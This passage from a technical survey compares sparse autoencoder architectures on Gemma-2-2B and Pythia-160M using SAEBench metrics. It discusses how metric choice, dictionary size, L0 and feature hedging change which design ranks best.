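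$$\frac{C_{\text{abs}}}{C_{\text{abs}} + C_{\text{main}}}$$

If the main latents contribute 1 and the others contribute 3, absorption on that token is 0.75. Other tokens score 0, and the final score is the average over all tokens the classifier gets right. SAEBench's charts show 1 minus this average, so higher is better.

The remaining four metrics intervene on latents. In RAVEL, the evaluator encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies the values of certain latents from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. If the latents separate facts cleanly, the model will place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. An optimization procedure uses 7,000 examples to learn which latents to copy. The score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how often other facts stay the same. A supervised method that can also learn its own directions reaches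 0.87, which Karvonen and colleagues use as an approximate ceiling.

Unlearning tests whether an autoencoder can help remove hazardous biological knowledge from a model. The evaluator finds latents that are common on biology texts and rare on Wikipedia, then sets them to a negative value whenever they activate. Karvonen and colleagues try 16 combinations of settings for each autoencoder and report the lowest accuracy on hazardous-biology questions among those that preserve more than 99% accuracy on unrelated exam subjects. They wanted more than one test of this kind, but Gemma-2-2B scored too low on the alternatives for a further drop to be meaningful.

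Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. The evaluator sets to zero the latents most relevant to gender and tests the classifier on balanced data:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the change, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. For the autoencoder above, Neuronpedia lists a score of 0.37 with 20 latents removed, so removing them closed 37% of the gap.

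Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to datasets with several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. The evaluator trains one classifier per class, deletes the latents most relevant to class $i$, and measures how the accuracy of the classifier for each class $j$ changes from $A_j$ to $A_{i,j}$:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

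If the deletion lowers the matching classifier's accuracy by 0.20 and the others' by 0.03, the score is 0.17. Karvonen and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign but treat higher scores as better, so this version uses drops in accuracy.

SCR and TPP set latents to zero instead of steering with them because pushing a few latents hard enough may change the model's behaviour even if a concept is spread over many. Setting latents to zero removes the concept only if the evaluator has found all of them. The main results for both metrics use 20 latents, few enough for a person to inspect by hand.

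### How the seven architectures differ

The original ReLU design penalizes the sum of activations, which discourages latents from being active but also pushes the active ones below their proper strength. Google DeepMind (2024) described this as a struggle to balance detecting which features are present with estimating their strength. Five of the other designs address it by changing how a latent becomes active or how the penalty counts it:

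- **Gated** uses one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its strength, and penalizes only the decision.
- **TopK** has no sparsity penalty, because it simply keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each token.
- **BatchTopK** keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more than $k$ and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch comparison.
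- **JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is on the number of active latents, for which training uses an approximate gradient.
- **P-anneal** starts with the ordinary penalty and gradually replaces it with one that is closer to a count.

All these designs ask the dictionary as a whole to reconstruct the activation. Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named after Russian nesting dolls, add the requirement that smaller parts of the dictionary do the same job on their own. Let $h_{1:m}$ be the activations of the first $m$ latents and $W_{1:m}$ their directions. Apart from a standard auxiliary term, the loss is

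$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| x - (W_{1:m} h_{1:m} + b_D) \right\|_2^2$$

With 65,536 latents, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ are 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents appear in all five terms, while the last 34,816 appear in only one. Early latents therefore have to be useful on as many tokens as possible, and later latents can specialize.

The effect on absorption is clearest in a small language model that Bussmann and colleagues studied, which was trained on simple children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent activated on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". An autoencoder with 1,000 latents had a separate "Lily" latent, and its female-words latent no longer activated on "Lily". In an ordinary autoencoder, this means one fewer latent is active on "Lily" without harming reconstruction, because the "Lily" latent's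 direction can include the female component.

In a Matryoshka autoencoder, suppose the female-words latent is in the first group and the "Lily" latent is in the last. If the general latent doesn't activate on "Lily", the first four reconstructions all lack the female component, which increases four terms of the loss. Training therefore keeps the general latent active, and the "Lily" latent only needs to add what is specific to that name. Bussmann and colleagues trained a 25,000-latent Matryoshka autoencoder on the same model and found latents for individual names as well as a female-names latent without gaps.

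However, representing "Lily" now takes two active latents instead of one. At a fixed L0, this leaves fewer active latents for the rest of the activation, so reconstruction should get slightly worse. The early latents are also trained for several reconstructions at once, so they may not be ideal for the complete one. Training takes about 50% longer with five nested groups.

### The order at 65,000 latents

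SAEBench's Matryoshka autoencoders use BatchTopK to select active latents, so comparing them with ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders isolates the effect of the nested loss. The table gives the ranks that Karvonen and colleagues report for the 65,000-latent autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, along with Bussmann and colleagues' result for automated interpretability. Matryoshka's ranks are for L0 between 40 and 200 unless a row gives another range. A dash means the papers describe no clear order.

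| Metric | Matryoshka | ReLU | Other designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | 5th | 7th | BatchTopK 1st, TopK 2nd, JumpReLU 3rd, Gated 4th, P-anneal 6th |
| Feature absorption | 1st | 7th | P-anneal ahead of Gated |
| RAVEL | 1st | 7th | – |
| SCR | 1st | 7th | – |
| TPP | 1st | 7th | – |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 1st or nearly so | 1st only at L0 above 200 | Scores close together |
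| Automated interpretability | Similar to BatchTopK | – | Several score lower |
| Unlearning | – | Similar to the others | – |

The papers present most scores as charts, but Karvonen and colleagues also posted the result files for individual autoencoders on Hugging Face. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used those files to check its own runs, and anyone re-ranking the architectures can start from the same files.

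Karvonen and colleagues say that Matryoshka performs best on five of the eight metrics. The count is slightly generous, since they describe Matryoshka on their project page as only near best on sparse probing. It also depends on how finely the benchmark divides each quality. SAEBench has four metrics for disentanglement and one for reconstruction, although its software also computes squared error, variance explained and other measures of reconstruction. If three of those had counted as separate metrics, and Matryoshka had trailed on each, it would have been best on five of eleven. If each of the four groups of metrics had counted once, Matryoshka would have led in two.

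Bussmann and colleagues designed the nested loss to reduce absorption, which is one of the benchmark's eight metrics. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the paper on that loss and the benchmark paper. This overlap does not make the absorption scores wrong, and other metrics unrelated to first letters agree with them. But a group with different concerns might have built a benchmark that didn't measure absorption.

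ReLU's low rank on absorption reverses an earlier result. In the December 2024 version of SAEBench, ReLU had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU, and Karvonen and colleagues warned that the newer designs had improved reconstruction but increased absorption. They then improved their ReLU training method, and the retrained ReLU autoencoders had the most absorption of all. They believe the original ones scored well because many of their latents were dead. A dead latent never activates, so it can neither absorb nor represent anything. The apparent trade-off between architectures was probably due to a flaw in one set of trained autoencoders.

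Karvonen and colleagues often found TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal hard to tell apart on metrics other than reconstruction. As an exception, P-anneal consistently beat Gated on absorption, although Gated was ahead on loss recovered. In a comparison of only those two designs, the choice of metric could therefore determine the winner.

Results from other language models suggest how small such differences can be. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a design with both positive and negative activations, compares TopK and JumpReLU on six SAEBench metrics in eight further combinations of model and layer. JumpReLU scores higher in 39 of the 48 comparisons and TopK in eight, with one tie. TopK leads on at least one metric in six of the eight settings. JumpReLU leads on SCR in all eight, by at most 0.03, but a lead that consistent is unlikely to be only noise. On TPP, TopK leads in two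 settings, by 0.01 each time. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* repeated TPP on one autoencoder with new random seeds and found that the scores had a spread of 3% to 20% of their average, so gaps of 0.01 may mean nothing.

### How the choice of metric changes the winner

Suppose two papers compare the same seven sets of autoencoders at an L0 of about 40. The first reports only loss recovered, as architecture papers typically did before SAEBench, and ranks BatchTopK first and Matryoshka fifth. The second reports only SCR, TPP and RAVEL, and ranks Matryoshka first. Both papers could be free of errors, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to expect the other's result.

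Bussmann and colleagues compare Matryoshka and BatchTopK sparse autoencoders with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. The Matryoshka autoencoder explains slightly less of the variance in the model's activations (70%, compared with 72% for BatchTopK) but does much better on absorption, with a rate of 0.05 compared with 0.49. It also represents a first letter with one latent on average, while BatchTopK uses three.

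Random variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.44, and experiments by Bussmann and colleagues also suggest a real trade-off. When they gave the full dictionary more weight in the nested loss, making the design more like BatchTopK, the language model's loss improved to about BatchTopK's level, but absorption and SCR got worse. Reducing the number of nested groups from five to three had the same two effects. Increasing it to ten improved absorption slightly but substantially worsened loss recovered and automated interpretability. Designers can therefore choose a point between the two architectures, but moving toward either one improves some metrics and worsens others.

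Part of the trade-off depends on how reconstruction is measured. At higher L0, Matryoshka reconstructions still explain less variance than BatchTopK's, but the language model predicts text about equally well with either. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the nested design may preserve the parts of the activation that the model uses and lose parts that matter less. Matryoshka would then still look worse than BatchTopK when compared on variance explained, but almost no worse when compared on the language model's loss.

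The advantage on concepts also has limits. Bussmann and colleagues tested their design on models that play chess and Othello, where researchers can list board features in advance. It did about as well as the other architectures at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. They attribute the weaker results to the models' small size. In SAEBench, the design also shows no advantage on SCR for Pythia-160M.

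A majority vote between Matryoshka and BatchTopK is nevertheless fairly stable on Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka is ahead on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and Bussmann and colleagues found that it beat BatchTopK on sparse probing at every L0 they tried. That gives it five of the eight metrics, and it would still have four of seven if a designer dropped one of those five. Dropping the whole disentanglement group would make the result less secure, because Matryoshka would be ahead on absorption and sparse probing and BatchTopK on loss recovered, with automated interpretability too close to call.

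### The dispute over a combined score

Karvonen and colleagues wrote when they announced the benchmark that "we cannot combine the results into a single number without obscuring tradeoffs". The figures for Matryoshka and BatchTopK show how much would depend on the choice of scale. Take variance explained as one column and 1 minus absorption as another. Matryoshka scores 0.70 and 0.95, and BatchTopK scores 0.72 and 0.51. If $w$ is the weight on reconstruction, BatchTopK wins only if

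$$0.02\,w > 0.44\,(1 - w)$$

which requires $w$ to be above 0.956. Almost any average of the raw scores therefore favours Matryoshka. But if each column is first rescaled so that the worse of the two architectures gets 0 and the better gets 1, BatchTopK wins whenever $w$ is above 0.5. Nobody has measured how much variance explained is worth a given amount of absorption, and without that exchange rate neither scale is more correct than the other.

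Users also have different needs. Someone who studies a model's behaviour after replacing its activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions needs those reconstructions to be accurate. Someone who wants to find and delete a few latents related to gender cares more about SCR. A combined score would give both users the same recommendation, which could be a compromise that suits neither, because low L0 tends to help interpretability and high L0 tends to help reconstruction.

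One argument for a single score is that people have to choose an autoencoder anyway. A team that trains autoencoders for every layer of a large model can rarely do so for seven architectures, and a researcher who downloads one autoencoder needs a default. Without an official rule, they combine the metrics informally. Karvonen and colleagues do this when they count wins on five of eight metrics, or when they recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable balance. A published formula would at least let readers see the weights and dispute them.

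Automated research makes the need more urgent. In the comments on Karvonen and colleagues' announcement, a reader suggested that AI systems could use the benchmark's metrics to search for better autoencoder designs. Karvonen thought this plausible, since a short training run for six 16,000-latent autoencoders costs about a dollar. Such a search needs a rule for deciding which designs to keep. If the rule were to keep only designs that improve at least one metric without harming any other, few would pass, because there are eight metrics and they are noisy. Any looser rule involves weighting the metrics.

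A different objection is that the metrics need a common purpose before anyone can weigh them. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that researchers keep adding metrics without stating what a good dictionary is for. They propose that a dictionary's latents should be basic units of explanation, ideally matching concepts one to one. They derive five criteria from this: no redundant latents, no missing concepts, no latent that mixes unrelated concepts, no dead latents, and few active latents on any input. They treat most SAEBench metrics as indirect measures of several criteria at once.

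Their criteria justify including each column but don't determine its weight, and the criteria can conflict. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are concepts must leave concepts out or combine several in one latent, while one with too many will have dead or duplicate latents. Nobody knows the right number for a real model, so a designer has to decide which failure is worse.

Zhang and Wang also show that a single metric can depend on an unstated choice of weights. Automated interpretability usually weights each sampled latent equally, yet some latents account for far more of the activation than others. Across the autoencoders they tested, which had 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some autoencoders. The latents with the largest shares were also less interpretable and more redundant,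 so an equally weighted average can make an autoencoder look better than it will seem to someone who uses it to explain a model's output. Reporting the eight metrics separately does not avoid this problem, because each metric already averages over latents, words or tasks.

One compromise is to set minimum standards and then rank by the quality that matters most. SAEBench's unlearning metric does this by requiring 99% accuracy on unrelated subjects and then measuring the greatest loss of hazardous knowledge. A user could require that an autoencoder explain at least 70% of the variance and then choose the one with the least absorption, which would favour Matryoshka over BatchTopK at an L0 of 40. A minimum of 71% would favour BatchTopK instead. Choosing a threshold takes as much judgement as choosing a weight, but a user can more easily connect a threshold to a purpose.

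At low L0, ReLU comes last on loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, so a user who cares about what these metrics measure can exclude it without deciding which matters most. The remaining rankings differ mainly in whether they place Matryoshka above or below the designs that reconstruct better.

### What later projects adopted

SAEBench's choice of metrics led some later researchers to build on Matryoshka autoencoders. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the design's low absorption, strong results on probing and concept removal, and stable performance in larger dictionaries as reasons for choosing it.

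Google's open releases moved in the same direction, though on less explicit evidence. The first Gemma Scope, released in July 2024, used plain JumpReLU for more than 400 autoencoders on Gemma 2 models. Its successor, announced in December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), combines JumpReLU with Matryoshka training on Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says that Matryoshka training helps autoencoders "detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws".

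The technical report *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for using JumpReLU. The first is earlier evidence that it balances reconstruction and sparsity slightly better than other approaches. In SAEBench's ranking at 65,000 latents, however, BatchTopK and TopK are both ahead of JumpReLU at L0 below 100. The second reason is practical, since JumpReLU's training method can directly penalize latents that activate too often. With a strong version of that penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

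McDougall and colleagues report no SAEBench scores and do not compare autoencoders with and without the nested Matryoshka loss. They evaluate single-layer autoencoders on reconstruction, how often latents activate, and automated interpretability. Matryoshka autoencoders do not lead on reconstruction or automated interpretability in SAEBench, so these evaluations could not show their main advantage. McDougall and colleagues write that there is "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric", and they list as an open question whether Matryoshka autoencoders solve the splitting of general concepts.

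Google's decision is weak independent support for SAEBench's ranking. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the SAEBench and Gemma Scope 2 papers, so the Gemma Scope 2 team already knew the benchmark's results. Training speed, which is not among SAEBench's eight metrics, also influenced the choice. For the models in the release that span several layers, McDougall and colleagues typically trained with BatchTopK, because a fixed number of active latents allows faster computation on Google's chips, and then converted the result to JumpReLU.

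## Choosing dictionary size, sparsity and language model

The architecture ranking above comes from autoencoders with 65,000 latents, mostly at an L0 between 40 and 200, trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Changing any of these settings can change the ranking, even with the same metric. Matryoshka's lead is clearest in large, fairly sparse dictionaries on Gemma. It shrinks in smaller dictionaries and at higher L0, and on Pythia-160M its lead on SCR disappears.

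### How dictionary size changes the gap

Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries of 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents by averaging each architecture's scores over L0 values from 40 to 200. Loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rise with size for all seven architectures. Absorption worsens only slightly for Matryoshka but more for the other six. SCR falls for most designs but generally rises for Matryoshka. The gap between Matryoshka and the rest therefore widens with size. Karvonen and colleagues warn on their project page that Matryoshka's advantages may be small or absent in smaller dictionaries.

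Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four of the architectures again in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, largely following SAEBench's settings but using different training text. The table gives their scores for two designs on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 80. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Metric | BatchTopK, 16,000 | Matryoshka, 16,000 | BatchTopK, 65,000 | Matryoshka, 65,000 |
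|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.821 | 0.849 | 0.831 | 0.820 |
| 1 minus absorption | 0.907 | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.980 |
| SCR | 0.354 | 0.459 | 0.261 | 0.433 |
| TPP | 0.039 | 0.130 | 0.019 | 0.091 |
| RAVEL | 0.573 | 0.560 | 0.584 | 0.607 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.765 | 0.806 | 0.731 | 0.782 |
| Unlearning | 0.065 | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.062 |

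Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on SCR grows from 0.105 to 0.172 with the larger dictionary, which agrees with SAEBench. But here the lead grows because Matryoshka's score falls a little while BatchTopK's falls a lot. Automated interpretability scores do not rise reliably with size either. Ghosh and colleagues tested BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka at L0 values of 80 and 160, and the larger dictionary scores lower in five of the six comparisons. The evidence therefore supports the widening gap better than the claim that Matryoshka itself improves with size.

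Matryoshka leads on five of the eight metrics at both dictionary sizes, but the set of five differs. With 16,000 latents it leads on automated interpretability and trails on RAVEL, and with 65,000 these positions reverse. The RAVEL ranking also reverses at an L0 of 160, where BatchTopK leads by 0.009 in the smaller dictionary and Matryoshka by 0.005 in the larger one. These gaps are slightly bigger than the evaluation noise that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* measured for RAVEL. However, each score comes from a single trained autoencoder, so retraining could change the order.

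### Feature splitting and the number of deleted latents

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting explains why most designs score worse on SCR as their dictionaries grow. In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. Suppose a small dictionary represents gender with 10 latents, and a larger one uses 60 for different pronouns, names, titles and family words. SCR deletes 20 latents, which could remove gender completely from the small dictionary but would leave 40 of the 60 gender latents in the large one. A Matryoshka autoencoder should be less affected because its nested loss keeps broad concepts whole.

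Karvonen and colleagues also considered whether the designs without a hierarchy did worse at the larger size because the test changes a smaller share of the dictionary. Twenty latents are 0.12% of a 16,000-latent dictionary but only 0.03% of a 65,000-latent one. They compared the two sizes again with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents deleted. These designs still tended to do worse at the larger size, which they took as evidence for splitting or absorption.

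The check leaves some doubt. It varies the number of deleted latents but compares the two dictionaries at the same number, so the share deleted still differs by a factor of four. A more direct test would delete 5 latents from the smaller dictionary and 20 from the larger. ReLU also improved with size in this check, although it has no nested groups, but in Ghosh and colleagues' runs its SCR scores are lower in the larger dictionary.

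The two explanations also overlap. If each dictionary had a single gender latent, deleting 20 latents would remove it from both, regardless of dictionary size. The share deleted matters only if the larger dictionary spreads gender over more latents, which is what splitting means. The remaining disagreement is over whether the lower score reflects a defect. The larger dictionary is worse for a researcher who plans to inspect 20 latents by hand, but it may be no worse for someone whose software can find and delete 200.

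Ghosh and colleagues' results fit this reading. SCR and TPP scores, which are both measured by deleting exactly 20 latents, fall as the dictionary grows in all six size comparisons for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The RAVEL score, which uses an optimization procedure to set how many latents to copy, never falls. The larger dictionaries seem to separate facts at least as well as the smaller ones, but they need more latents to do it.

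### Equal training data and equal compute

Karvonen and colleagues trained every autoencoder for the same number of steps. Training compute grows in proportion to dictionary size, so a 65,000-latent autoencoder took about four times as much compute to train as a 16,000-latent one. With equal compute, the larger autoencoder would have trained on 125 million tokens instead of 500 million.

Training on less data could help the larger dictionary on SCR. Ghosh and colleagues trained the same designs on fewer tokens. With 50 million tokens, BatchTopK at an L0 of 80 scores 0.356 with 16,000 latents and 0.339 with 65,000, so size makes little difference. With 500 million tokens, the smaller dictionary scores 0.354 and the larger one only 0.261. The larger dictionary's score for 1 minus absorption also drops as the data increase, from 0.883 to 0.750.

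After 50 million tokens, Matryoshka's lead on SCR is 0.104 in the smaller dictionary and 0.089 in the larger one, so it does not widen with dictionary size as it does after 500 million tokens. A benchmark designer who equalized compute might therefore have reported a much weaker effect of dictionary size. These are again single runs, on a metric that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found can decline during training, so they show how much could depend on the training budget but don't establish how large the effect is.

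### Feature hedging in small dictionaries

A small dictionary may avoid splitting and absorbing concepts, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a problem that gets worse as a dictionary gets smaller. When there are too few latents, a latent for one concept also takes in part of a correlated concept that has no latent of its own.

Minimising reconstruction error causes the latent to mix correlated features. In one of the paper's examples, an autoencoder has a single latent and the data contain two perpendicular features of equal strength. The first feature appears alone on 30% of inputs and together with the second on 10%. A latent aligned exactly with the first feature has an average squared error of 0.10, because it misses the second feature whenever it occurs. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees toward the second feature lowers the error to 0.07, so training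 favours the mixed latent. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because the second feature never appears without the first.

To measure hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 128 and 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. They added 64 new latents to each one, continued training, and measured how much further the old latents moved along the new latents' directions than along random directions. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. In one example, a new latent activated on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this direction was for "rel", an attribute used in such links.

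Hedging was far stronger at 4,096 latents and below, but it persisted at 65,536. SAEBench's three sizes therefore range from a dictionary with heavy hedging to one with heavy absorption. The benchmark has a metric for absorption but not for hedging, although hedging may lower scores on other metrics such as sparse probing.

Hedging also matters for Matryoshka, because its inner groups act as small dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues gave the first group one thirty-second of the latents, which is 512 in a 16,000-latent dictionary and 2,048 in a 65,000-latent one. The larger first group should hedge less, which may be another reason Matryoshka compares better at larger dictionary sizes, but nobody seems to have tested this.

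Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two problems by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40, they multiplied the weight by about 0.75 at each step inward. Across ten training seeds, this version beat both a standard Matryoshka autoencoder and one without nested groups on TPP and sparse probing. SCR favoured a higher multiplier, so the best form of Matryoshka autoencoder depends on the metric. They could not fully explain this difference, since SCR and TPP are supposed to measure the same quality.

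### How the order changes with L0

Karvonen and colleagues found that above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka is often no better than the other designs. ReLU autoencoders with 65,000 latents score best on one-latent sparse probing in this range. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues' 65,000-latent ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 378 scores 0.819, compared with 0.782 for the better of their two Matryoshka autoencoders of that size. A paper that compared probing scores at only one L0 could therefore recommend Matryoshka if it used 80 and ReLU if it used 400.

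The ranking by loss recovered is clearer at low L0. The seven designs are well separated below an L0 of 100, but between 100 and 500 most perform about equally, with P-anneal and ReLU still behind.

TPP and RAVEL scores tend to be highest at L0 values above 400, well outside the range of 20 to 200 that researchers usually study. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a very sparse autoencoder has to combine several concepts in each active latent, which makes it harder to change one concept without affecting others. However, SCR, which is closely related to TPP, does not show this pattern. An evaluation at an L0 of 500 would give near-best TPP and RAVEL scores, but for autoencoders that few researchers would choose to interpret.

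Published comparisons do not always cover the same L0 values for each design. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) compares its own method with TopK autoencoders at five L0 values and 16,000 latents, but with only one Matryoshka autoencoder, which has 32,000 latents and an L0 of 40. The paper describes this as the only configuration available for Gemma-2-2B, although SAEBench's collection includes Matryoshka autoencoders at three sizes and six L0 targets. If Matryoshka did badly in such a comparison, the cause could be the design, the size or the sparsity.

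### Averaging over uneven L0 values

Averaging scores over many L0 values avoids relying on a single value but can introduce another bias, as in Ghosh and colleagues' RAVEL scores for 65,000-latent autoencoders. They trained six ReLU autoencoders over a wide range of L0 and two of each of the other designs. The last column is a simple average of the listed scores. Ghosh and colleagues do not use this average to rank the designs.

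| Architecture | RAVEL score, with L0 in brackets | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.573 (107), 0.580 (220), 0.594 (378), 0.646 (804), 0.642 (1,332), 0.683 (1,924) | 0.620 |
| Matryoshka | 0.607 (80), 0.624 (160) | 0.616 |
| JumpReLU | 0.582 (83), 0.630 (167) | 0.606 |
| BatchTopK | 0.584 (81), 0.619 (162) | 0.602 |

ReLU has the highest mean RAVEL score, but RAVEL generally rises with L0, and five of the six ReLU runs have a higher L0 than any run of the other designs. ReLU scores lower at an L0 of 107 than every other design does near 80, and lower at 220 than they all do near 160.

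Restricting the L0 range reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because one design's runs may cluster near 50 and another's near 190. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues say that their averages from 40 to 200 are mainly for studying how each architecture changes with size, not for comparing architectures. Even comparisons between sizes can mislead if L0 changes with size. With the same two sparsity penalties, Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU autoencoders have L0 values of 84 and 163 at the smaller size and 107 and 220 at the larger. A window from 40 to 200 would include both smaller autoencoders but only one of the larger ones.

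A fairer method is to plot each design's score against L0, compare the designs at the same few L0 values, and report where the curves cross. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several autoencoders with L0 values from 20 to 200 for such comparisons. Each design could instead use its own best L0, but this needs an upper limit. Without one, ReLU wins on RAVEL with 1,924 active latents, which is hardly sparse given that the original activation has only 2,304 numbers.

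### The risk of setting L0 too low

All these comparisons treat L0 as a free choice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value for a given model and dictionary, and that most published autoencoders have an L0 below it. They built artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 are active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. One with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them correctly, but in one with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several correlated features.

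Training favors mixing for much the same reason that it favors hedging. When only five latents can be active, an autoencoder built from the true features has a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained one with mixed latents has 2.73. Ranking by reconstruction at that L0 would therefore place the mixed dictionary above the correct one. This is a reason to doubt the usual comparison of reconstruction at equal sparsity, at least when L0 is too low.

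The correct L0 is unknown in real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of it. They computed the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latent directions, which should be lowest when latents mix features least. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this similarity rises sharply once L0 falls below about 200, and sparse probing scores peak near the same L0. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU is much better at probing when L0 is high, possibly because it can set a separate threshold for each latent.

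If an L0 of about 200 is right, much of the usual range is too low, and most of the evidence for Matryoshka's lead comes from autoencoders with somewhat mixed latents. But the figure is uncertain. On one Gemma layer the similarity curve is almost flat over a wide range, so researchers can use it to rule out very low values but not to find the best one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison of the two designs also used probes with 16 latents. With one-latent probes, Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders all score higher at an L0 of 80 than at 160. The best L0 may therefore depend on how many latents a researcher combines.

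Other work also raises concerns about very low L0. Zhang and Wang found that sparser autoencoders concentrate more of their activation in a few dominant latents for 17 of 18 combinations of architecture and size on GPT-2 small. They ask whether greater sparsity separates concepts or mostly suppresses the weaker latents. On artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that Matryoshka does best overall but less well at low L0, apparently because many of its latents die. Better training might fix that, so a low score at one L0 is not necessarily a lasting weakness of the design.

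### Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M

A method's lead can disappear when the language model changes. Reconstruction follows similar trends on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, but results on SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption differ substantially. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR, for instance, does not appear on Pythia. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's limited abilities. These metrics depend on concepts such as spelling, profession and gender, and if Pythia represents them weakly, even a good autoencoder can recover little. They therefore base their main comparisons on Gemma.

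The explanation is plausible and consistent with some of Ghosh and colleagues' numbers. At an L0 of 163, a 16,000-latent ReLU autoencoder scores 0.273 on SCR for Gemma but only 0.102 for Pythia. Low scores leave less room for architectures to differ. Their RAVEL scores for ReLU on Pythia are within 0.02 of 0.50 at every L0 they list. They also note that SAEBench's software supports RAVEL and unlearning only on Gemma models.

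But Karvonen and colleagues did not test the explanation directly. SCR already divides by the improvement that a classifier trained on the right concept can achieve, which should correct for some of Pythia's weakness. The two models also differ in much more than ability. They come from different developers, and the autoencoders read layer 8 of 12 in Pythia and layer 12 of 26 in Gemma. Dictionaries with the same number of latents also differ in size relative to the activation, which is another reasonable measure. Pythia's activations have 768 numbers and Gemma's have 2,304, so a dictionary with 65,536 latents is 85 times as large as the activation in Pythia and 28 times as large in Gemma.

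Running the benchmark on several sizes of Pythia would help separate the effect of ability from these other differences. Without such a test, it is risky to set the Pythia results aside because the metrics work poorly there. The main evidence that they work poorly is that they don't distinguish between the designs, but this would also happen if Matryoshka's advantage were specific to Gemma.

### Larger dictionaries and newer models

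Karvonen and colleagues evaluated Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders, with dictionaries from 16,000 to 1 million latents, on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Loss recovered and automated interpretability keep improving up to 1 million latents, while absorption, SCR and TPP get worse. The trade-off therefore continues well beyond 65,000 latents and holds on a model over four times as large. These autoencoders all use JumpReLU, so they provide no evidence on whether Matryoshka's lead keeps growing.

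The scores also vary a lot between layers of the same model. Unlearning scores are close to zero at the last layer tested in each model, whatever the dictionary size, while sparse probing scores improve in later layers. Some of the difference between Gemma and Pythia could therefore come from the choice of layer.

There is still little evidence from newer models. Ghosh and colleagues ran the benchmark on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, but used only one dictionary size, so their results cannot show how the gap between designs changes with size on that model. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU autoencoders with 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. In their reconstruction tests on the outputs of attention layers, the larger dictionary restored the model's performance less stably,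 contrary to the usual trend. He, Wang and colleagues suggest splitting and absorption as possible causes.

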